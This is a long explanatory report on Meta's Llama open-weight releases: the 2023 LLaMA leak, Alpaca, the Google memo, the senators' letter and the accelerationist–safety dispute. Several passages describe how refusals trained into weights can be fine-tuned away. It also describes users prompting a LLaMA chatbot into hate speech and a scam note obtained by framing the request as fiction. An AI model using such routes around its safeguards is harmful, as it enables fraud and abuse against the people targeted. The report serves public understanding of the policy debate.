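# Meta's Llama releases in the dispute between accelerationists and AI safety advocates

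## Open weights, refusals and the two sides

Llama is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it between February 2023 and April 2025. Meta let people download Llama, whereas OpenAI and Google let the public use their leading models but kept them on their own computers. Llama therefore became the standard example in a dispute over whether companies should publish powerful AI. Accelerationists want AI to develop and spread as fast as possible, while AI safety advocates want limits on its development or release because they fear severe misuse or a loss of human control. In 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a family called Muse, which it first kept closed and then partly opened.

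### What the weights contain

A language model takes text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights (or "parameters") are the learned numbers it uses. They start out random. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a passage, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). Meta did this for Llama 2 over two trillion tokens. Training produces a file of weights, which for the largest Llama 2 contains 70 billion numbers and takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

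A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. It continues a request for help with a crime as it would any other text. Meta released the first LLaMA, as it then spelled the name, only as a base model.

Chat models learn to refuse requests during further training of a base model, as Llama 2-Chat shows. Meta first trained the base model on 27,540 examples of a prompt with a good response, adjusting the weights based only on the responses. Then people wrote prompts, compared pairs of the model's answers, and marked which was better and whether each was safe. Meta used about 1.4 million of these comparisons to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and then adjusted the chat model's weights so that its answers scored higher. Where a polite refusal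 scored higher than a harmful answer, the refusal became the more likely response.

Training a model to refuse requests shifts the probabilities of its responses. That change is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate component. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters around it, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave them off. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of new examples. The procedure is the same whether the examples teach it to summarise contracts or to answer requests it used to refuse.

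Meta invites developers to tune Muse Spark Open for their own purposes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the software for doing so supports both training on examples and reinforcement learning (training against a score). Meta used the same two methods to train refusals into Llama 2-Chat. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, but that training is also stored in the weights that developers can tune.

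### Servers and downloads

When people use a model through a company's servers, the company keeps the weights. It can log and limit requests, close accounts, replace the model overnight and choose its customers. When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, the public could use it through Meta's website and app, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Developers needed a place in a "private preview" for select partners to connect their own programs to it. Fortune (2026) judged this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

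Once someone downloads a model, Meta cannot see how they use it on their own machine. Meta can remove the file from its own site but cannot delete the copies, as it found when the first LLaMA leaked a week after its announcement. The licence still legally binds users, but Meta has to find them to enforce it.

The contrast is somewhat weaker in practice, because many people use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) through hosting firms, which can keep logs and cut off customers much as Meta can. Size also limits who can run a model themselves. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which at one byte each fill 816 gigabytes, and Meta suggests running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is out of reach for most households, but not for a criminal group or a government. Smaller models need much less hardware. The 30-billion-weight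 Muse Glimmer runs on a single graphics processor, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

Llama's users can inspect and change the weights but cannot see the training data (*Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?*, CJR, 2024). This is one reason critics reject Meta's description of the models as "open source AI".

### The accelerationists

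According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. The article describes the name as a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long championed research on AI risk. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

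Two months after the announcement, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter another pseudonymous founder, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive forms of this tendency. They then borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness, and conclude that a civilisation should keep many competing experiments going. In their view, regulators reduce variety and work from models far too crude for a chaotic system.

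The step from genes to economies is a loose analogy. Fisher's theorem concerns inherited differences in reproduction, where "fitness" means only success at leaving copies. Even if the analogy held, it would predict more of whatever spreads, which may or may not be good for people. Jezos and bayeslord partly accept this, professing "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

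The *Notes* do not mention open source, but a supporter could easily come to favor it, since published weights let thousands of people experiment where a few companies would otherwise decide. By December 2023, Verdon held that developers should open-source AI and not build it in secret, according to the site Best of AI's summary of the Forbes article. The founders also insist that they do not oppose all safety work. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord has called "reliability engineering" valuable while wanting "the apocalyptoids" to lose.

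The best-known accelerationist text on open models is "Why AI Will Save the World", by Marc Andreessen, an investor who put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. His venture capital firm, a16z, published it on its website on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). Andreessen dismisses the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, end employment or deepen inequality. He writes that the idea that AI might decide to kill people is a "category error" because AI is code that people own and control, with no goals of its own. He accepts a fifth risk, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and proposes enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence. He argues that stopping the spread of AI would take a police state because AI is only "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses.

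Andreessen ends his essay with a plan that favors neither open nor closed models. He wants large companies and startups to build as fast as they can, without government protection from competition. He also wants open source AI to "freely proliferate", with no regulatory barriers, so that students can learn from it and people without money can use it.

Andreessen's argument is weakest where it treats AI as "math and code". Free courses do teach how language models work, but few organisations can afford the training run that produces a leading model's weights. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 70 times as much computation to train as the first LLaMA had seventeen months earlier. A handful of companies decide whether to make such weights public, and a government could regulate that decision without seizing anyone's graphics cards. Andreessen is right, though, that once the weights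 are out, only very intrusive policing could get them back. For the same reason, safety advocates conclude that the time to decide is before release.

The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated the whole text, also objected. He doubts that people control these systems as fully as Andreessen supposes, since language models were inventing court rulings though no one had designed them to. Jacobs is not a safety campaigner and sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

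### The safety advocates, and people in neither camp

Research on AI risk is much older than Llama. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the subject in 2005. The subject reached a wide public in 2023 through two appeals, which The New Atlantis describes. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed.

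Andreessen saw self-interest in such support because strict rules could shield established companies from competitors. The rules could have that effect, but people with a motive can still be right, and Andreessen himself concedes that their arguments should be answered on their merits.

Safety advocates worry mainly about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, such as writing malicious software or planning an attack. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, was referring to misuse when he said of open models, as CJR reports, "People fine-tune models for their own purposes", some of them very bad. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

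Open weights directly affect the risk of misuse, because users can train away a model's refusals. The link to loss of control is less direct. If a published model has a dangerous flaw, its developer cannot repair or switch off the copies. But a laboratory could also lose control of a model it had never published, so keeping weights private does not remove this worry.

Plenty of people who defend open models belong to neither camp. Yann LeCun, who helped to found Meta's AI laboratory and was its chief AI scientist when LLaMA came out, thought language models were best as an aid to writing. He defends open release, but not with e/acc's arguments from physics. Many academics want weights because without them they cannot study how a model works or repeat one another's experiments. In July 2022, seven months before LLaMA, a project of several hundred volunteers called BigScience published BLOOM,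 a model with 176 billion weights, under what it called a Responsible AI License. The French government helped to pay for it. The campaigner Daniel Jeffries warns in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* of a future in which people can reach powerful models only through companies' servers. Some people share positions with both camps. Emad Mostaque signed the letter asking for a pause, and he also founded Stability AI, a company known for open image generators.

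### Irreversibility against concentration

The argument for withholding weights is that a company can't recall them once it publishes them. If it only serves the model, it can correct mistakes after release. Before publishing the weights, it has to be confident about how the model behaves now and what strangers could turn it into later, with methods that may not exist yet. Wide distribution adds to the risk because a few of the model's millions of users will want to do serious harm, and some kinds of harm take only a few people.

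How much the permanence of an open release matters depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm the model makes possible beyond what search engines, books and closed models already allow. If that risk is close to zero, it matters little that the release can't be undone.

The other side mainly fears concentration of power. If only a few companies hold the weights, they decide who may use AI and for what, and a government that wants to control its citizens' access needs to pressure only those companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this the focus of an August 2026 essay, which argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). He called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted by Constellation Research). On this view, wide access is safer than control by a few because many actors check one another.

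Whether equal access to a model gives attackers and defenders equal protection depends on the threat. A bank with a good model can look for holes in its own software before a thief with the same model finds them. The case is much less clear for a new disease, where a defence may take months to make and distribute. The balance also requires open models to be roughly as strong as closed ones, and Kitson (2026) notes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

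Defenders of open release also argue that it allows public scrutiny, because outsiders who have the weights can run tests that a company never thought of or would rather not see. Hinton replies in CJR that people cannot scrutinise an AI model as they can ordinary open-source software. He is right that nobody can read 70 billion weights the way a programmer reads code, but safety researchers often experiment on them.

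### Meta's releases, 2023–2026

Sizes are in billions of weights. "Active" weights are the share that a model uses for any one token.

| Date | Model | Size | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Weights for approved researchers; non-commercial licence |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Download; commercial use under an acceptable use policy |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8, 70 | Download; commercial use under an acceptable use policy |
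| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | Download; commercial use under an acceptable use policy |
| 25 September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | Download; commercial use under an acceptable use policy |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 | 70 | Download; commercial use under an acceptable use policy |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 109, 400 (17 active in each) | Download; commercial use under an acceptable use policy |
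| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | – | Meta's website and app; private preview for select partners |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 | Download |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (Muse Spark 1.2) | 816 (42 active) | Download; Muse Model License with limited commercial terms |

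## The leak of the first LLaMA in March 2023

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*, which invited academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories to apply for access. Meta would decide case by case, and its licence ruled out commercial use "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Successful applicants received a link to download the complete weights. This was a compromise between OpenAI's practice of keeping weights on its own servers and BigScience's open publication of BLOOM, and it lasted a week before the weights leaked.

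### A small model that matched GPT-3

LLaMA was unusually good for its size. Other developers had looked for the mix of model size and training text that gives the best results for a fixed training budget. Meta's team cared more about the cost of running the finished model, which is lower for a small one, so they trained small models for much longer than usual (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). The standard advice was to train a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Meta trained its 7-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, and it was still improving.

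The table gives the MMLU scores that Touvron and colleagues report. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores about 25%. The file sizes are calculated from the number of weights.

| Model | Weights (billions) | MMLU score (%) | File at 16 bits per weight | File at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 | 35.1 | 13 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 | 46.9 | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
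| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 | 57.8 | 65 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 | 63.4 | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 43.9 | unpublished | – |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | 67.5 | unpublished | – |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 | 69.3 | unpublished | – |

The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which the paper has a GPT-3 score, with less than a tenth of the parameters. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had better models by 2023. Touvron and colleagues cite an MMLU score of 77.4 for one of them, well above that of any LLaMA model. The leak therefore gave the public a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that fits on a single graphics processor, but not the best AI of the day.

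Before release, Meta's researchers tested the models for toxic language, two kinds of social bias and false answers, and wrote that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". None of these tests measured how someone could deliberately misuse the models, for example to commit fraud.

### The torrent and the takedowns

On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday 2 March and gives the user's name as llamanon. A torrent lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone then filed a request to add the torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked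 to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes this as mockery of the application process. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the torrent with the version Meta had distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known online as shawwn, found the torrent too slow. Among the files that had already arrived, he noticed the leaker's download link from Meta, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. The link still worked, and Presser announced it on Twitter. Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then copied everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and ninety minutes later his download script worked again.

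Meta responded with takedown requests. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to remove copies of LLaMA, and the site complied. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March, 17 days after the leak, a contractor claimed copyright in LLaMA and said that Presser's page and most of the copies other users had made of that page infringed it. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages, including Presser's. His page held a script for downloading the weights, but the weights were stored elsewhere, and the notice did not affect the torrent.

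Meta publicly defended its approach. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that the company would also continue its open research.

### Laptops and a $600 chatbot

Early commentators expected hardware to limit both the harm and the benefits of the leak. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, because most people could not run the largest version.

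Within days of the leak, the smaller versions of LLaMA could run on ordinary computers. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software that runs LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor. It uses quantisation, which rounds each weight to fit in 4 bits instead of 16. Because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, the program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each, which it multiplies by the 4-bit numbers to roughly recover the original weights. This shrinks the file by about three-quarters, with some loss of accuracy. By 11 March Simon Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, had the 7-billion version running on a MacBook from a 4-gigabyte file. In a note that Willison later quoted, Gerganov wrote that he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly".

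The other obstacle was that LLaMA was a base model, awkward for anyone used to ChatGPT. Presser guessed on 6 March that turning it into a personal ChatGPT would take two years at most. A week later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a version that followed instructions. The Stanford team started with 175 human-written tasks with answers. They gave samples to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and had it write and answer more tasks in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100.

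Five of the students then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The near-tie was a surprise, including to the students. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The prompts were mostly everyday requests such as writing emails, which do little to expose gaps in knowledge, and the team found that Alpaca made things up more often than the OpenAI model.

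Taori and colleagues also put a demonstration online, with a filter for harmful content and a watermark so that others could recognise its output. They soon took it down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The recipe and the 52,000 examples stayed public. The team had argued from the start that publishing the recipe would help bad actors as well as defenders, but that the research benefits outweighed this. They had also said that anyone who trained their own copy could get round the safeguards. They held back Alpaca's weights while they asked Meta for guidance.

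Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, which reproduced Alpaca's training within hours on one consumer graphics card. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a grid W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a trained correction, BA, where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a typical grid measures 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. People can also share B and A without sharing Meta's weights. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Wang's version could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a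 credit card.

According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky saw Alpaca's low price of $600 as a threat to companies like OpenAI, because a competitor could train on their models' answers. But the $600 covered only the last step, fine-tuning, which took 24 processor-hours and used answers from a model that OpenAI had paid to train. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta had used 82,432 processor-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter base model, over 3,400 times as many, and more than a million to train the largest. At the $2 an hour that Presser quoted for renting such a processor, that comes to about $165,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $2 million for the largest.

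### The Google memo

A Google researcher drew much larger conclusions in an internal memo, which an anonymous person shared on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A "moat", in business slang, is whatever stops competitors from copying a company. The researcher argued that while Google and OpenAI were squabbling, "a third faction has been quietly eating our lunch", meaning open source.

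Most of the case is a timeline. Vicuna, released on 19 March after llama.cpp and Alpaca, cost $300 to train and used ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In early April, people compared Berkeley's Koala with ChatGPT, and more than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference. The author inferred that small models that many people improve at once will overtake large ones, and that customers will not pay for a restricted model when a free one is about as good. The author therefore argued that Google should publish some weights itself. The author named Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its design for free and it could put their work straight into its products.

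The author also argued that Google's and OpenAI's control over how people use their models was "a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead. This is an argument about marginal risk, and it holds only for tasks the free models can do. In spring 2023 they could write a passable phishing email, but they could not do everything GPT-4 could.

The memo was one employee's opinion. SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that published it, included a note saying that it and other researchers it had asked disagreed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought the memo was genuine but rejected its conclusions. The author was right that fine-tuning had become cheap and that volunteers worked quickly. The business forecast has been less accurate. Meta's rivals still sell access to closed models in 2026, and Meta, which the memo named as the winner, now keeps its own strongest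 model closed. The comparisons with ChatGPT measured how much people liked short answers to ordinary questions, so a small model that had learned to imitate ChatGPT's manner could do well on them and still know much less.

### What people said at the time

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher who would later help to train the refusals out of Llama 2, made the prediction that people remember. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," he tweeted. "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." (Phishing is tricking people into giving up passwords or money by posing as someone they trust.)

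Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that nobody knew everything such models could do, so each one in circulation meant "rolling the dice" on someone finding a dangerous ability in it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes him and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Meserole thought Meta had tried for a sensible balance but ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model that was still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious person who went looking. Two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak that June.

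Presser gave the fullest defence of spreading the weights. On *llama-dl*, the page with his script, he wrote that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the tools professional researchers have. His answer to "AI alarmists" who ask whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements was "No, but we're not there yet." He recalled that people had called GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, too dangerous to publish, and that four years later hardly anyone cared about it. He told The Verge that LLaMA's successors might do harm by phoning grandparents all day to talk them out of their bank details. He still expected the gains to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, but gave no basis for that ratio.

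Presser shared the accelerationists' impatience with "alarmists", but he argued from fairness between amateurs and professionals, not from e/acc's theory of evolution. Di Ferrante feared a monopoly in which only OpenAI and a few others could serve complex models. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that "openness creates more benefits all around". It also reported an early abuse, in which users prompted BasedGPT, a chatbot built on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, into producing hate speech. The chatbot's maker noted that he had obtained the weights legitimately.

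Biderman criticized the leaker, arguing that companies will share less of their research if people break the terms of access. Her fear was reasonable, but Meta opened Llama 2 to almost everyone four months later.

### Whether gated access can work

Ladish blamed "open sourcing", although the release was formally gated. The restriction may have offered little protection, since everyone given access received a complete copy. If each of n people with access has an independent chance p of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, the risk is about 2% with 20 people and about 95% with 3,000. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) estimated that thousands of people had access to LLaMA and thought it very likely that at least one would want to leak it. The threat of discovery did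 not prevent the leak, although Presser assumed that Meta could identify the leaker from the link in the torrent.

The leak is good evidence that a company can't give a model's weights to thousands of strangers and expect them to stay secret, but it is poor evidence about other kinds of restricted access. A company that answers researchers' queries from its own servers never gives them the weights, and one that shares weights with five laboratories runs a far smaller risk than one that shares them with thousands of people. Such restrictions hamper research that needs the weights, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, and they don't stop all misuse, since other researchers had already bypassed the content filters of models run on company servers.

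After the torrent appeared, Meta's licence mainly restrained the people least likely to do harm. Stanford's team waited for guidance while 4chan users ran the model at home. *Runaway LLaMA* took this as a reason for openness, but someone who thought the model dangerous could equally take it as a reason never to share the file.

### Whether Meta could take the weights back

The evidence that the leak could not be reversed is much stronger. Meta quickly made a legal claim, which the large websites honoured, but the weights stayed in circulation. Closing the original link gained Meta an hour and a half. Two months after the leak, the Google memo described new work on the leaked weights. Even Stanford's attempt to withdraw a demonstration, rather than weights, failed in practice because the recipe was already public and Wang's version was online.

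Takedowns made copies somewhat harder to find, and the licence still constrained businesses, which have more to lose in court than hobbyists. But the misuse Ladish had in mind needs only a criminal with a laptop, so these limits offered much less protection than they would if the danger came mainly from large companies.

### Whether the spam came

A fair test of Ladish's prediction would require finding a rise in personalised spam and tracing it to LLaMA. In March 2023 neither he nor his critics had done either. Tracing is especially hard because nobody logs the text a downloaded model generates, the text need not carry any mark of its origin, and a spammer could get similar text from ChatGPT or older open models. An investigator would probably have to find LLaMA on the spammer's computer.

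Kapoor and Narayanan offered indirect evidence that the fear was overblown. Slightly weaker open models, such as GPT-J, had been available for years, and apart from one research study they knew of no documented case of anyone using such models maliciously. They did know of plenty of careless or greedy uses, such as students cheating, a science-fiction magazine overwhelmed by machine-written submissions, and search-engine spam. Since these came to light, they reasoned, malicious uses probably would have too. They proposed that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared in "the next few months".

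Their colleague Matt Salganik pointed out a gap in that reasoning, which is that some misuse is much easier to notice than other misuse. An editor can see that 500 bad stories have arrived, but the target of one well-written phishing email may never suspect that a machine wrote it. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that software can detect machine-written text fairly reliably in bulk, even if it errs on single messages. This is plausible for posts on a public website, but only mail providers could run such a check on private email. Kapoor and Narayanan did call for more disclosure. They asked companies that host models to publish audits of abuse, and social media platforms to study how much machine-written misinformation they carry.

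Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that the hard part of a scam is finding the few people who will fall for it, not writing the messages. They cited a paper by Cormac Herley, who proposed that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years studying internet use in Nigeria, objected that the scammers' stories had grown more plausible over time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this as a compelling reason not to rely on Herley. Their argument was weakest against the personalised spam that Ladish had predicted, since they themselves thought that personalised conversation, more than cheap text, was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation.

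The absence of reported cases in March 2023 is therefore weak evidence against a sudden wave of spam and almost no evidence against a slow, hidden increase. It is even weaker evidence about stronger models. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA was about as capable as a system OpenAI had built three years earlier. Presser was sure that LLaMA would do no great harm, but allowed that a model might become dangerous "at some point between now and 10 years from now".

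## The senators' letter to Meta in June 2023

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley, of Missouri, was its senior Republican. They gave Meta nine days to answer (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2023). The letter had no legal force and proposed no new rule, but the subcommittee was holding hearings to prepare AI legislation.

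### The case against the release

The senators first conceded much of the case for openness. They called open source software and data "an extraordinary resource" and accepted that outsiders with the full model can find flaws and run tests that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not readily allow. They also worried that competition would suffer if a few companies held all the expertise.

Their main objection was that a published model stays available to criminals for good, whereas a company can, "at least at this stage", update a centralised model when people abuse it. The leak had already shown that Meta could not get the weights back. It is less clear how much protection updating gives. The senators cited the use of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open image generator, to make pornographic fakes of real people, but they also cited the use of the closed ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud.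 They misreported one figure, writing that such fakes feature women 96% of the time. The headline of the article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

The senators had little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had closed its Alpaca demonstration. The senators attributed the closure to false and troubling answers, but didn't mention the hosting costs that Stanford's team had also cited. Otherwise they offered a forecast much like Ladish's, writing that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model.

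The senators also wrote that Meta appeared to have failed "to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" or even to consider the ethics of the release. This was partly unfair, since Meta had tested LLaMA for toxic language, bias and false answers. But it had published no test of deliberate misuse, which was what worried the senators. They also had good reason to write that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, since everyone it approved received a complete copy.

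The letter ended with nine questions. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They asked how Meta tracked misuse, including fraud against users of its own platforms, and what it had done during training to prevent harmful answers. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers query the model on Meta's servers instead, and whether it would publish a safety report like the one OpenAI wrote for GPT-4. The last two questions were about privacy, including whether Meta had trained LLaMA on its users' posts.

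The sixth question, which remains the most relevant, was whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model should not be public, based on, for example, its capabilities or parameter count. Parameter count would have been a poor test, since LLaMA had outperformed the much larger GPT-3. A limit based on capabilities makes more sense, but someone has to measure them before release.

### The note from a supposed son

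The senators' most concrete example was a request to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money". They wrote that ChatGPT would refuse, while LLaMA would produce the note and would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They took this as a sign that Meta had done little to restrict the model.

Meta had indeed done little, but the senators were comparing models that differed in two ways. LLaMA's weights were in public hands, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT on its own servers. ChatGPT was also a chat model that OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests, while LLaMA was a base model without such training. The difference in training is enough to explain the result. A base model on OpenAI's servers might well have written the note, and Meta could publish a chat model that refuses such requests, as it did six weeks later with Llama 2-Chat. To learn what openness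 adds, the senators would have had to compare an open chat model with a closed one and see how much work it took to get the note from each.

The senators did not say which version of LLaMA produced the note or how often, which matters because a base model does not reliably follow instructions.

The example shows that Meta released a model with no refusals to remove, so a swindler who knew nothing about fine-tuning could use it as it was. But it is weak evidence about marginal risk, because most swindlers can write a few lines in the voice of a son in trouble, and some could probably get them from ChatGPT by calling the request a scene in a story. A language model would help a fraudster more by writing thousands of notes, each tailored to its target, and continuing the conversation with anyone who replied, but a single note doesn't test whether the model can do this.

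### Meta's response and the critics

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA, or the model underlying it, would power AI agents for small businesses and people who make content for Meta's apps. A week after the letter, VentureBeat cited a report that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Meta does not appear to have published a written answer to the nine questions, and Blumenthal did not mention one when he discussed the letter at a hearing in July.

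Several researchers and executives told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called it a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models next, regulating open source without passing a law. Such pressure could work on a small hosting firm with no lobbyists, but it did not stop Meta from releasing Llama 2 far more freely than the first LLaMA.

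Vipul Ved Prakash ran Together, a company behind an open project to recreate LLaMA's training data. He had also helped create a widely used spam filter, and he was confident that spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to produce messages. His experience counts for a lot on bulk spam, but less on personalised fraud, where a model only has to be cheaper than a person writing to each victim.

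Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, gave the most careful defence of the release. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, and he wanted government and researchers to develop rules for large models. But he thought the release was "not an unacceptable risk", because the models were smaller and less capable than the best closed ones and not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones. He added that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, Falcon, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. Manning's comparison of sizes is weak for the same reason that a size limit would be, but he was right that better closed models existed. Falcon's release is a strong argument against any rule that applies only to American companies, but it is no defence against the complaint that Meta had been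 careless in February, before Falcon came out.

Other critics suspected that OpenAI or Microsoft had influenced the senators. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was acting through OpenAI and feared open models as much as it had once feared Linux, the free operating system. Neither offered evidence of coordination, and Microsoft's conduct fits Weber's theory badly. Microsoft had invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI, but Fortune (2023) reported in July that its cloud service would also power Llama 2.

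### Altman's testimony and the fear of licences

The suspicion drew on a hearing that Blumenthal and Hawley had held on 16 May, three weeks before they wrote to Meta. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), presented the letter as a follow-up to the hearing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed there a new agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Altman had an obvious interest in licensing, since OpenAI could afford lawyers and audits that a volunteer project could not.

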